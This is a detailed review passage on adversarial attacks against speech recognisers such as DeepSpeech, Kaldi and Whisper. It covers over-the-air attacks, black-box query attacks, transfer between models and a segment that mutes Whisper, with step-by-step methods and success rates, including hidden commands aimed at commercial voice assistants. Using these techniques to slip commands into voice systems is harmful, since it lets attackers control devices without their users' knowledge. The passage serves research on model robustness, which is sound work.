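The short echoes lasted 512 samples, or about 0.03 seconds at 16,000 samples per second, and the long ones half a second. Simulating the long echoes kept the attack working in the most reverberant room, but the perturbation had to be louder. In three other rooms, the attack succeeded one or two times out of 20. When furniture or a wall blocked the direct path, only one example still worked, in an office with the loudspeaker outside an open door. Error rates generally rose with distance in tests from one to six metres.

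Schönherr and colleagues argue that the low success rates matter little, because an attacker can compute many examples and keep the best. This is reasonable if the attacker has somewhere to test them. They also conclude that an attacker does better without any information about the room. The word error rates support this. With speech as the carrier, the rate was 42% for random rooms and 65% for rooms resembling the real one. But each version produced six exact successes out of 60 over speech, music and birdsong together, so a more cautious reading is that knowing the room didn't help.

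Two more attacks on DeepSpeech were played aloud. Szurley and Kolter's perceptual attack worked in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes, so the test avoided the main difficulty. Metamorph (2020) relied on a database of measured room responses, according to Schönherr and colleagues. Ettenhofer and colleagues say that what appears to be the same attack worked from up to six metres away, even without a line of sight. That is 12 times the distance in Yakura and Sakuma's test.

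| Attack | Target | Setting | Result | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Real room, 1.5 m | 60–96%, apparently of words | 1.3–1.7 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | Real room, 0.5 m, and FM radio | 10 of 10 plays on each channel, for six selected examples | 0.2–13.4 dB |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | 100 simulated rooms | 63–65% of sentences, 50% with masking | – |
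| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Real room, about 3 m | 0 to 5 of 20 examples | 3.2–7.7 dB, averaged over short segments |

The success rates in the table are not comparable, because they count words, plays, sentences and examples.

### Live speech and the timing problem

In all of these attacks, one loudspeaker plays the altered recording, so the original sound and the perturbation reach the microphone aligned. To alter live speech, an attacker has to compute the perturbation before the person speaks and start playing it at the right instant. Sound takes about three milliseconds, or 47 samples, to travel one metre. Dörr and colleagues found that a shift of less than one slice can ruin an adversarial example for DeepSpeech.

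A universal perturbation, which works when added to many different recordings, solves the first half of the problem. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, computed one for Mozilla's DeepSpeech from 5,000 Common Voice clips. Their method goes through the clips one after another:

1. It adds the current perturbation to the next clip and checks the transcription.
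2. If the transcription is still close to the original, it searches for the smallest extra change that spoils it. To do so, it raises the CTC loss of the original text, where a targeted attack would lower the loss of a new one.
3. It adds this change to the perturbation and cuts off any sample that exceeds the loudness limit.
4. It repeats the process until the perturbation spoils enough clips from a separate set.

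Neekhara and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the number of single-letter edits between the original and new transcriptions exceeded half the length of the original. The perturbation succeeded on 89% of the clips that were not used to create it at an average distortion of −32 dB, and on 56% at −42 dB. Random noise of the same loudness was far less effective. Raising the distortion above −32 dB did not improve the success rate.

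The universal perturbation from Neekhara and colleagues only partly answers a question Carlini and Wagner had left open, which was whether a single perturbation could make DeepSpeech write a chosen phrase whatever the speaker said. The universal perturbation produces only errors, not a chosen phrase. Neekhara and colleagues also added it directly to audio files, always starting at the first sample, so they didn't test whether it works when played through a loudspeaker or started at another point in the speech. Researchers later used the same idea to create a short universal audio segment that attacks OpenAI's Whisper.

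AdvPulse (2020) uses a perturbation shorter than a second, which an attacker can play at any moment while someone is talking. The search for this perturbation tries it at random positions within the speech, just as other attacks try random rooms. The attacker chooses the result, but AdvPulse targeted systems that pick from a short list of commands or speakers. Making DeepSpeech output a whole chosen sentence over live speech is much harder.

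### Noise that protects a conversation

People who don't want a nearby device to transcribe them face the same timing problem, though they only need to garble the text. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to produce sound that would disrupt whatever speech was likely to follow, without guessing the next words. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of noise, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later.

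Computing each piece of noise takes 14 milliseconds, so most of the half-second delay is available for recording and playback. A conventional attack took more than three seconds to process two seconds of speech, so its noise no longer matched the speech by the time it was ready.

Chiquier and colleagues limited the noise to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude (−42 dB) and compared it to a quiet air conditioner. They tested the noise on an independent PyTorch version of DeepSpeech, not Mozilla's.

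| Noise added to the speech | Relative amplitude | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% |
| White noise | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| White noise | 10% | 47.1% |
| Conventional attack, applied too late | 0.8% | 20.5% |
| Forecast noise | 0.8% | 80.2% |
| Conventional attack with the whole recording known in advance | 0.8% | 100.9% |

The forecast noise caused more transcription errors than white noise with more than 12 times its amplitude. Reverberation interferes less with disrupting transcription than with a targeted attack, because echoes also cause errors. Chiquier and colleagues found that they didn't need to model the room during training, and report that the method also works over the air in real rooms.

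The protection depends heavily on the eavesdropper's speech recognition model. On wav2vec 2.0, a newer model that the network had not trained against, the word error rate rose only from 3.8% to 28.0%, so an eavesdropper using it would still get most of the conversation. The speaker usually can't know which model is in use, and someone who keeps the recording can try a better one later. The first two and a half seconds of speech are also unprotected, because the network needs to receive audio before it can respond. The designers intended the conversation to remain understandable to people, so a human eavesdropper can still follow it.

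*VSMask* (2023) uses the same kind of forecasting to add noise to live speech so that others can't clone the speaker's voice from a recording.

### How much louder a robust attack has to be

Set beside the success rates in simulated rooms, the listening results of Qin and colleagues give a measure of the trade between robustness and audibility:

| Version of the attack | Success in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Listeners who heard noise in the originals |
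|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, not built for rooms | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Built for rooms, not masked | 63% | 100% | 6% |
| Built for rooms and masked | 50% | 83% | 6% |

Masking made the robust examples less noticeable, but they failed more often, and 19% lost their robustness during the extra step. Schönherr and colleagues found a similar result in real rooms. When they kept the noise close to the hearing thresholds, successes with short simulated echoes fell from five out of 20 to none. With long echoes, the number stayed at two out of 20, but the perturbation was much louder to begin with.

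Yakura and Sakuma also reported the quietest examples that worked in at least half of the plays. The examples that worked in all ten plays needed louder noise, with an SNR 0.4 to 6.1 dB lower, depending on the clip and the phrase. The average difference was 2.6 dB, or nearly twice the noise energy.

Yuan and colleagues' songs had an SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB as files and less than 2 dB in the versions for loudspeakers. In their survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% heard something abnormal in the files, depending on the style of music, and about 65% did in the loudspeaker versions. The stronger the noise they allowed for during the search, the more the song resembled the spoken command, so making an attack too robust lets people hear the command.

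At the levels they used, nobody made out any word of the commands, even after several plays. On average, 40% of the participants blamed the noise on the loudspeaker or compared it to a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. In Yakura and Sakuma's survey, between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something odd about the examples that worked every time, and some compared the sound to a bad phone connection.

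## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

An attacker who can send tens of thousands of recordings to a commercial speech service can make it transcribe a chosen command, even if the service returns only text. An attacker who can't send any recordings has to use another model to compute the sound or rely on general knowledge of how recognisers process sound. Such sounds often cause errors in recognisers the attacker has never tried, but they rarely produce a chosen sentence unless they contain something close to the spoken command.

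### Breeding a perturbation

Without gradients, an attacker can change samples at random and keep the changes that help. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (*Did you hear that?*, 2018) did this with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. They attacked a small network that classifies one-second clips as single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop" and returns a probability for each word.

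To turn a "yes" into a "no", the algorithm works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the recording and adds a little random noise to some of the samples in each copy.
2. It sends every copy to the network and scores it by the probability of "no".
3. It picks pairs of parents at random, with a preference for high scores.
4. It mixes the samples of each pair to produce a child, which may combine useful changes from both parents.
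5. It occasionally adds fresh noise to a child, then returns to step 2 with the children as the new generation.

Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips, each of one word from a set of ten, and added noise to try to make the model classify each clip as each of the other nine words. The noise affected only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample could change by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,767. Within 500 generations, 87% of the 4,500 attempts succeeded, and the median attempt took 37 seconds. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 altered clips and chose the original word 89% of the time and the target word 0.6% of the time.

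The researchers used a genetic algorithm partly because they believed nobody could efficiently compute gradients through the MFCC step, but Carlini and Wagner did so the same month.

Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, extended the method to Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They used the same 100 Common Voice clips as Carlini and Wagner, but each target consisted of just two words, drawn from the 1,000 most common in English. The score was the CTC loss of the target. They restricted the noise to frequencies above 7,000 hertz, where human hearing is less sensitive, and adjusted how often the algorithm added noise:

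new rate = α · old rate + β / |best score now − best score before|

When the best score barely improves, the second term grows, and the extra noise can push the search out of a dead end.

Random changes become inefficient near the goal, when only a few samples still need adjusting. So once the transcription was within two letters of the target, the attack switched to estimating the gradient. It changed one sample slightly, measured the change in the loss, and divided that by the change in the sample. Doing this for every sample of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step, so the attack tried only 100 randomly chosen samples at each step.

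DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of the clips as the exact target within 3,000 generations, and 22% within 1,000. Taori and colleagues don't give the number of queries, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about 300,000, which is consistent with 3,000 generations of about 100 recordings each.

Taori and colleagues also report that the final transcriptions were 89.25% similar to the targets, but this figure overstates the attack's success because they divided the number of wrong letters by the length of the original sentence, which was usually longer than the target. On average, 2.3 letters were wrong. The targets were two common words, or perhaps 11 characters including the space, so about a fifth of the target was still wrong.

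The altered recordings had a 94.6% correlation with the originals. If the noise is unrelated to the recording, that corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB. Noise at that level is fairly loud, although its high frequencies make it less noticeable.

Both experiments were much easier than producing a full sentence. The word classifier had only ten possible answers, and every query revealed how close the attacker was to the target. DeepSpeech can output almost any text, but the targets were short, and Taori and colleagues used greedy decoding. If an attack gets each character right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it produces an 11-character target without errors 57% of the time and a 50-character sentence only 8% of the time.

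Later recognisers resisted the genetic algorithm even when the goal was only to cause errors. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran it for 2,000 rounds on seven models that transcribe whole sentences. At an SNR of 20 dB, the models' word error rates rose by only 7 to 20 percentage points.

### When the service returns only text

Taori and colleagues describe the system they attack as a service that returns only text, but their attack requires the scores for individual letters. A provider can withhold these scores, and several commercial services do.

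Zheng and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, called Occam. The finished text only shows whether an attempt worked, so the quantity to minimise is

loss = distance from the original recording, if the service writes the target; infinite otherwise

Starting from the original recording is hopeless, because almost every small change leaves the loss infinite. Occam therefore starts at the other end:

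1. A speech synthesiser produces an ordinary recording of the command. The service transcribes it correctly, but so would any listener.
2. The attack blends this recording with the harmless one. It keeps halving the range of possible mixtures until it finds one that the service only just transcribes as the command.
3. It makes random changes with a slight pull towards the harmless recording. It keeps a change only if the result is closer to that recording and the service still writes the command.
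4. It records which kinds of change have worked and tries more of them. Because a recording has tens of thousands of samples, it works on one group at a time.

The attack can discard any change that takes the audio further from the harmless recording without querying the service, because such a change is useless whatever transcript the service returns.

Zheng and colleagues chose ten common voice commands and attacked the speech-to-text services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. Every attempt succeeded, largely because the method starts with a recording that already works and accepts only changes that keep it working. The average SNR, 14.4 dB, is more informative. It means the recording had about 27 times the energy of the perturbation, roughly the same ratio as in Yuan and colleagues' songs when delivered as files.

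| Attack | What the recogniser returns | Target | Search effort per example | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Probability of each word | One of ten words | Up to 500 generations | 87% |
| Taori and colleagues | Scores for each letter | Two common words | About 300,000 queries | 35% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Text only | One of ten commands | About 30,000 queries | 100% |

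Occam used a tenth of the queries and far less information than the attack by Taori and colleagues, probably because finding a working example is harder than making one quieter. Still, 30,000 queries with a five-second clip add up to about 42 hours of audio. Abdullah and colleagues point out that most providers charge for each query and that a large number of queries may alert the provider. The attack delivers its result as a file, so the audio doesn't have to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

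### Nine copies of DeepSpeech

Adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether they also transfer between speech recognisers, under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker.

They trained nine DeepSpeech models on the same LibriSpeech recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and other random choices. They then trained another set of models that all shared the same seed. They picked 98 test recordings that all the models transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to turn them into 11 target phrases such as "open the door". They kept several versions of many examples, from quiet ones that barely worked to louder ones that produced the target with high confidence.

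None of the 17,243 adversarial examples made another model output the target phrase, not even a model with the same seed. The target wasn't among the other models' ten most likely transcriptions either. The examples are not independent, since they come from at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, but the negative result is still very clear.

A second attack, which allowed louder noise and kept only high-confidence examples, also produced no examples that transferred. The paper reports 239,968 examples in a table and 250,000 in the text. The table's total omits the row for "open the door", and including it brings the total to 304,261.

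Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics cards used for training, which don't always perform calculations in the same order, so rounding errors differ from one run to the next. Over a long training run, these tiny differences can lead to networks that transcribe ordinary speech similarly but respond differently to a carefully tuned perturbation.

Transfer became possible when the target was very close to what the recogniser would have transcribed anyway, but an attacker gains little from such a target. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of "Mary had a little lamb" and "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the model's second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the loud ones transferred. For the third most likely, the figures were 3% and 31%. A louder example raises the target's score further above the scores of other transcriptions, so the target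 is more likely to remain the top transcription on a slightly different model.

General errors transfer between models more easily than chosen phrases. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) took targeted examples made for Deep Speech 2 and tested them on a Transformer, a newer type of network that can relate distant parts of a recording directly. They also tested the Transformer's examples on Deep Speech 2. The error rate against the attacker's sentences was about 100% in both directions, so the attacks failed to produce the chosen sentences. However, examples made for the Transformer raised Deep Speech 2's error rate against the true text from 10.9% to 81.2%. Examples made for Deep Speech 2 raised the Transformer's rate only from 4.4% to 17.9%. The researchers suggest that the Transformer's examples did more damage because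 their noise was louder.

### Recognisers with a common ancestor

In one early exception, some of the songs that Yuan and colleagues had made to fool Kaldi also worked on iFlytek's commercial recogniser, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had adapted the same trained Kaldi model. Recognisers adapted from the same model may share weaknesses that separately trained ones don't.

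By 2022 it had become normal to build different speech recognition models from the same pretrained network. Developers of wav2vec 2.0, for example, first train a large network on speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining), and the network learns to produce a useful internal description of the sound. Training it further on a much smaller amount of transcribed speech (fine-tuning) turns it into a recogniser. Anyone can download the pretrained network and fine-tune a private copy.

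Olivier and Raj tested transfer between such models and between ordinary ones. In the table, a high number in the third column means the untargeted attack worked, and a low number in the last column means the targeted attack worked. The hours are the amount of transcribed speech used for fine-tuning.

| Model attacked directly | Model that received the result | Untargeted attack: WER against the true text | Targeted attack: WER against the attacker's sentence |
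|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
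| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

An encoder-decoder model uses one network, the encoder, to represent the sound and another, the decoder, to produce the text. The two LSTM models in the first row share an encoder, but the attacker's sentence was still almost entirely lost.

When Olivier and Raj transferred an attack between the two base versions of wav2vec 2.0, the second model transcribed roughly half of the attacker's words correctly, with an error rate of 48%. They believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognisers. An attacker would still be far from controlling the system, because a command with every second word wrong will often do nothing. They tested 100 recordings and only three target sentences.

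Shared pretraining could explain this. Let E be the pretrained network, which turns sound into an internal description, and let A and B be two output layers that turn the description into text. Suppose adding a perturbation δ to the audio x moves E(x + δ) close to E(y), where y is a real recording of the target phrase. Both A and B have learned to transcribe E(y) correctly, so both should output the target. In practice, the transfer would be incomplete because fine-tuning also changes E a little, and because the attack only has to make A output the target, not match E(y) exactly.

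Another of Olivier and Raj's experiments supports this explanation. They attacked the pretrained base network without any transcript or output layer, by pushing its description of the sound as far as possible from the original. At an SNR of 20 dB, the two recognisers fine-tuned from that network had error rates of 82% and 96%, while no other model exceeded 24%.

But shared starting weights can't fully explain why the attacks transfer. Targeted examples made on the large model still partly worked on the base model, even though the two models differ in size and started from different weights. Olivier and Raj therefore think that the pretraining method also plays a part. They warn that a company that fine-tunes a public model may be giving attackers a good copy of its private one.

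### Substitutes for commercial systems

An attacker who doesn't have a model similar to the target can try to train one. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) trained a substitute model to imitate commercial recognisers and used it to help compute adversarial examples. According to Abdullah and colleagues, an example took about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, and the attack worked through a loudspeaker from 5 centimetres to 2 metres away.

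The attack needed a twentieth of the queries Occam needs, but it was less dependable. It used the confidence scores that some services return, and Zheng and colleagues criticise it for covering only a limited number of commands. When they repeated the attack on five services, about half of the examples worked. Three of the services returned no scores, so they left out that part of the method when testing those, which may have lowered the success rate.

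Zheng and colleagues also built NI-Occam (NI stands for non-interactive), an attack that sends no queries. It uses Kaldi as its substitute and hides a command in music. During the search, it adds strong random noise to the song and gradually fades the noise out. The noise weakens the song's influence, so the search has to build up the features of the spoken command instead of relying on small details of the music.

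When played through a loudspeaker, these recordings fooled Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, Amazon Echo and iFlytek's assistant an average of 52% of the time. The signal-to-noise ratio was 9.65 dB. After one hearing, volunteers recognised the command in 6.4% of the recordings.

The two attacks add different kinds of sound, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from the nine DeepSpeech models. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation need not resemble the target phrase, and it depends on the quirks of one network. NI-Occam recreates part of the spoken command and blends it into the song so well that people have trouble separating the two. Any good recogniser might pick up such a command, so NI-Occam's output is closer to the hidden commands of 2015 and 2016 than to an ordinary adversarial example.

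### Exploiting the feature extraction

Speech recognisers use different networks, but many share the hand-designed steps that extract features from the audio before the network runs. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Butler, Wilson and others, 2019) presents four ways to distort a spoken command so that people cannot understand it but these features stay largely intact.

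Reversing a short slice of sound doesn't change the strengths of its frequencies. Suppose a slice has the samples 1, 2, 3, 4. Its Fourier transform has components with strengths of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The reversed slice, 4, 3, 2, 1, has the same strengths. Only the phases (the points at which the waves start) differ, and the MFCC calculation ignores them. If an attacker reverses every short slice of a command, each slice keeps its frequencies, but the joins between slices become jagged and the command sounds like noise. The match is only approximate in a real recogniser, because its slices overlap and start at different points from the attacker's.

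Butler and Wilson tested the distortions on 12 speech or speaker recognition systems, seven of them proprietary, and fooled all 12. Abdullah and colleagues report that the attack takes about ten queries and a few seconds, and that it works through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres away. The result is audible noise, like the black-box commands of 2015 and 2016.

Kenansville, published in 2021 by some of the same researchers, keeps the speech intelligible to people, but the attacker can't choose the resulting transcription. The attack splits the recording into frequencies and deletes the weakest ones, which people hardly notice but recognisers may depend on.

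The permitted SNR determines how much the attack may delete. Suppose a slice has five frequencies with energies of 900, 80, 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 1,000. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack may remove 1% of the energy, or 10 units, so it deletes the two weakest frequencies. At 10 dB, it may remove 100 units, so it deletes all but the strongest.

According to Abdullah and colleagues, the Kenansville attack needs no more than 15 queries and was then the only attack on speech recognition that worked over a telephone network. That would make it useful for evading telephone surveillance.

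Olivier and Raj later found much weaker effects. On clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, Kenansville did not significantly raise the error rate of any of their seven models at an SNR above 20 dB. Below that level, listeners could easily hear the distortion. The examples published with the original attack came from poorer recordings, so Olivier and Raj suspect that it works best on speech that is already hard for recognisers to transcribe. Phone calls often sound worse than audiobooks, so their result doesn't rule out using Kenansville on calls, which seems to be the use it suits best.

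### Changing the description instead of the samples

The strongest recent evidence on transfer comes from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. Their attack uses a self-supervised network, as wav2vec 2.0 does, but it changes the network's description of the sound and then turns the result back into speech:

altered recording = V(E(x) + d)

Here E is WavLM, a pretrained network that describes each slice of the recording, and d is the attacker's change to that description. V is a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such descriptions. The attacker uses full access to OpenAI's Whisper-small to find the d that makes the correct transcript as unlikely as possible under that model. Two penalties discourage sudden jumps between slices and excess energy at high frequencies. The search takes about ten seconds per recording.

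Liao and colleagues then gave the same altered recordings to other models:

| Recogniser | Relation to the model used for the attack | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | The same model | 75% |
| Whisper-large | Same family, much larger | 53% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Different design and training | 42% |
| HuBERT | Different design and training | 40% |

Whisper-small's error rate on the unaltered recordings was 4.75%. When Liao and colleagues removed the attack from the search but kept the vocoder, the rate was 6.6%, so the conversion back to speech did not cause the errors. An older attack produced a higher error rate on Whisper-small, 99.5%, but on other models the new method's error rates were an average of 26.6 percentage points higher than those of the best older attack.

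The reason is probably similar to the one for wav2vec 2.0. Changing a general description of speech affects something that many recognisers rely on, whereas changing individual samples can exploit a quirk of one network. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 were themselves pretrained with self-supervision, so this method may fool them more easily than recognisers trained in other ways.

The altered speech sounded fairly natural. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals when they compared the two, and noticed no distortion in 92% of the clips they heard without the original. The volunteers' transcripts had an error rate of 5.5%.

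In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the error rate was 78% for altered recordings, compared with 7.5% for unaltered ones played in the same way. Liao and colleagues don't say which recogniser they used for this test, so it may not count as a black-box result. They tested no commercial service and tried only to cause errors, not to produce a chosen sentence.

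## Do the attacks work on the recognisers that replaced DeepSpeech?

The attacks work on newer recognisers, at least when the attacker has the model. With full access, researchers have made every newer design they tried transcribe most recordings as a sentence they chose, often with fainter noise than some older designs needed. The largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper make fewer errors under attack than the small ones, but still far too many to be useful. Attackers also have new targets in Whisper. For example, a burst of noise shorter than a second, played before the speech, can make it write nothing.

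### What changed in the design

DeepSpeech gives letter probabilities for each slice of sound and leaves the timing to CTC. Many of its successors are encoder-decoders with attention, whose decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the decoder gives every slice a weight and averages the encoder's descriptions accordingly, which is what "attention" means here. It also takes account of what it has already written:

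P(text | sound) = P(token 1 | sound) · P(token 2 | sound, token 1) · …

An attacker no longer has to spread the letters of the target text over the slices of audio, and the number of slices no longer limits the text's length. The first token matters most because every later token depends on it. Any word can also depend on any part of the recording, so a sound at the beginning can affect the whole transcript.

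Self-supervised encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 take raw audio samples instead of MFCCs, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate gradients through an MFCC step. Attackers can also use the public encoders as stand-ins for private models built on them, as the transfer tests showed.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder whose main novelty was the amount of training data. OpenAI trained it on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, more than 200 times as much as Mozilla used for the first DeepSpeech. The extra data made it much better at handling background noise and unfamiliar recordings, so it was reasonable to hope that it would handle adversarial noise too.

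### The 2018 attack on seven newer models

Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's method on the seven models from their transfer tests. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings. For each one, they chose whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original and allowed 5,000 steps, as in the DeepSpeech experiment.

| Model | Exact success | SNR | WER against the attacker's sentence |
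|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 17.0% |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 4.6% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 0% |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 100% | 32 dB | 0% |

The noise used to attack the LSTM with CTC had 50 times as much energy as the noise used against the Transformer with CTC, but the attack still failed on nine recordings in 100.

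A second attack in the same study, projected gradient descent (PGD), caused more errors in the LSTM models than in the Transformers, so the earlier result doesn't prove that Transformers are easier to attack. PGD searches for the most damaging noise within a fixed limit. Each step changes the noise to raise the loss of the correct text. If the noise is then too strong, the attack scales it back to the limit, so noise at twice the permitted amplitude is halved.

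Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal. PGD only has to cause transcription errors, while Carlini and Wagner's method has to make the model output one exact sentence, so a model could be vulnerable to the first attack and still resist the second. The settings may also have contributed, because Olivier and Raj used the same ones for all seven models, and settings that suit a Transformer may not suit an LSTM. The LSTM cells can't be the whole reason for the failures, because DeepSpeech also has an LSTM layer and Carlini and Wagner succeeded against it every time.

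Under both attacks, encoder-decoders were harder to attack than the same encoders used alone with CTC. Olivier and Raj suspect that the extra depth makes the gradients less useful for the attack's search. If so, the advantage might disappear against an attacker with a better search method.

### Whisper and two kinds of noise

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, then tested four English-only and five multilingual versions of Whisper. They attacked 75 LibriSpeech recordings with PGD and 17 with a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the target sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

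The original attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was particularly hard to change. Olivier and Raj therefore counted that token's loss twice. Suppose the target has three tokens with losses of 6, 1 and 1. The first token normally contributes 6 of the 8 units of loss, or 75%. With double weight it contributes 12 of 14, or 86%, so it has more influence on the search.

The table compares the multilingual versions with an ordinary Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. White noise at 0 dB has as much energy as the speech, while adversarial noise at 40 dB has one ten-thousandth as much energy as the speech.

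| Model | Parameters | WER, clean | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | Chosen sentence, of 17 clips | Average SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 | 35.1 dB |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 | 32.0 dB |
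| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 | 26.6 dB |

Whisper small is the version closest in size to the LibriSpeech Transformer. It made far fewer errors than the Transformer in white noise (52% compared with 89%) but about as many under PGD (61.5% compared with 63.2%). Whisper's huge training set helped with random noise but did almost nothing against adversarial noise. For all five multilingual versions of Whisper, the faint adversarial noise caused slightly more errors than white noise with 10,000 times its energy.

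Under PGD, Whisper large made about a third as many errors as Whisper tiny, but it still got one word in three wrong, which makes its transcripts of little use as captions.

The targeted results are less certain. Each clip counts for six percentage points, so the difference between 9 and 14 successes could easily be luck. Olivier and Raj state that they counted a success only if the SNR was above 30 dB, but successes on the medium and large models averaged less than that, so this can't be true of those models. The larger models probably needed louder noise, which the success rates don't show. On the English-only versions, the attack succeeded on 13 to 17 clips at around 40 dB, so training in many languages may have made Whisper somewhat harder to attack this way.

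Whisper's support for many languages also creates a weakness. Unless the user specifies the language, a multilingual Whisper model first guesses it from the audio, and an attacker can target this guess instead of the text. The guess is easy to change because it is a single choice from a list. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 steps and noise at 45 dB to make Whisper medium misidentify the language of recordings in seven languages. With the wrong language selected, the word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. Italian, which had much more training data, was less affected. A universal perturbation, trained on only 70 sentences to make Whisper identify any recording as Serbian, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

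### A sound that means "the end"

Whisper's vocabulary includes special tokens that don't represent words. Before transcription starts, the software gives the decoder a marker for the start of the transcript, one for the language and one for the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. The decoder then adds tokens until it produces the end marker. If the end marker comes first, the transcript is empty.

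Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that makes this happen. Carlini and Wagner had silenced DeepSpeech too, but they had to compute new noise for each recording and suppress the letters in every slice, 250 of them in five seconds. With Whisper, the attacker only has to change one token. Raina and colleagues could therefore use a single segment, s, placed in front of any recording:

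maximise P(end marker first | s, then x₁) · P(end marker first | s, then x₂) · …

Here x₁, x₂, … are the 2,864 LibriSpeech clips used for training. Multiplying the probabilities favours a segment that works on every clip. For example, with three clips, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give a product of 0.73, while 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 give 0.20.

The segment lasted 0.64 seconds, and no sample could exceed 2% of the maximum amplitude that an audio file can store. Raina and colleagues computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, which were the English-only and multilingual versions of four sizes. They didn't attack Whisper large. The search took half an hour on one data-centre graphics card for the smallest models and about eight hours for the medium ones.

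| Multilingual model | Muted, LibriSpeech | Muted, three other English datasets | Muted, translating from four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.0–99.3% | 94–99.9% |
| Base | 99.5% | 97.4–99.9% | 8–73% |
| Small | 98.7% | 93.5–99.5% | 39–66% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 95.2–96.9% | 11–51% |

The adversarial segment muted the English-only models on 98.6% to 99.7% of the LibriSpeech clips and at least 92% of clips from the other English datasets, which contained TED talks, BBC television and volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. A random segment of the same length had no effect.

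The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, these failures averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the recordings it skipped entirely, though the segment still cut their transcripts to an average of 25 words. Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token was to the segment and to the speech. In the medium model, it was more than 20 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech when the attack worked, but more sensitive to the speech when the attack failed.

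A segment made to mute one size of Whisper never muted another. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end marker having no real sound. Every model has to learn roughly the same thing about the word "boy", and all four sizes store it close to "boys", but nothing in the training data ties the end marker to a sound, so each model places it somewhere different among the words. Some segments trained against several models at once muted two sizes, but none muted three.

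The muting segment is easier to hear than the paper's term "imperceptible" suggests. Raina and colleagues ran no listening test and expect the segment to sound like static. It is quiet, with a peak about 24 dB below that of a recording whose loudest sample is 10,000, but it plays before the speech starts, so nothing masks it. They added it directly to the files, so their results don't show whether it still works when played through a loudspeaker.

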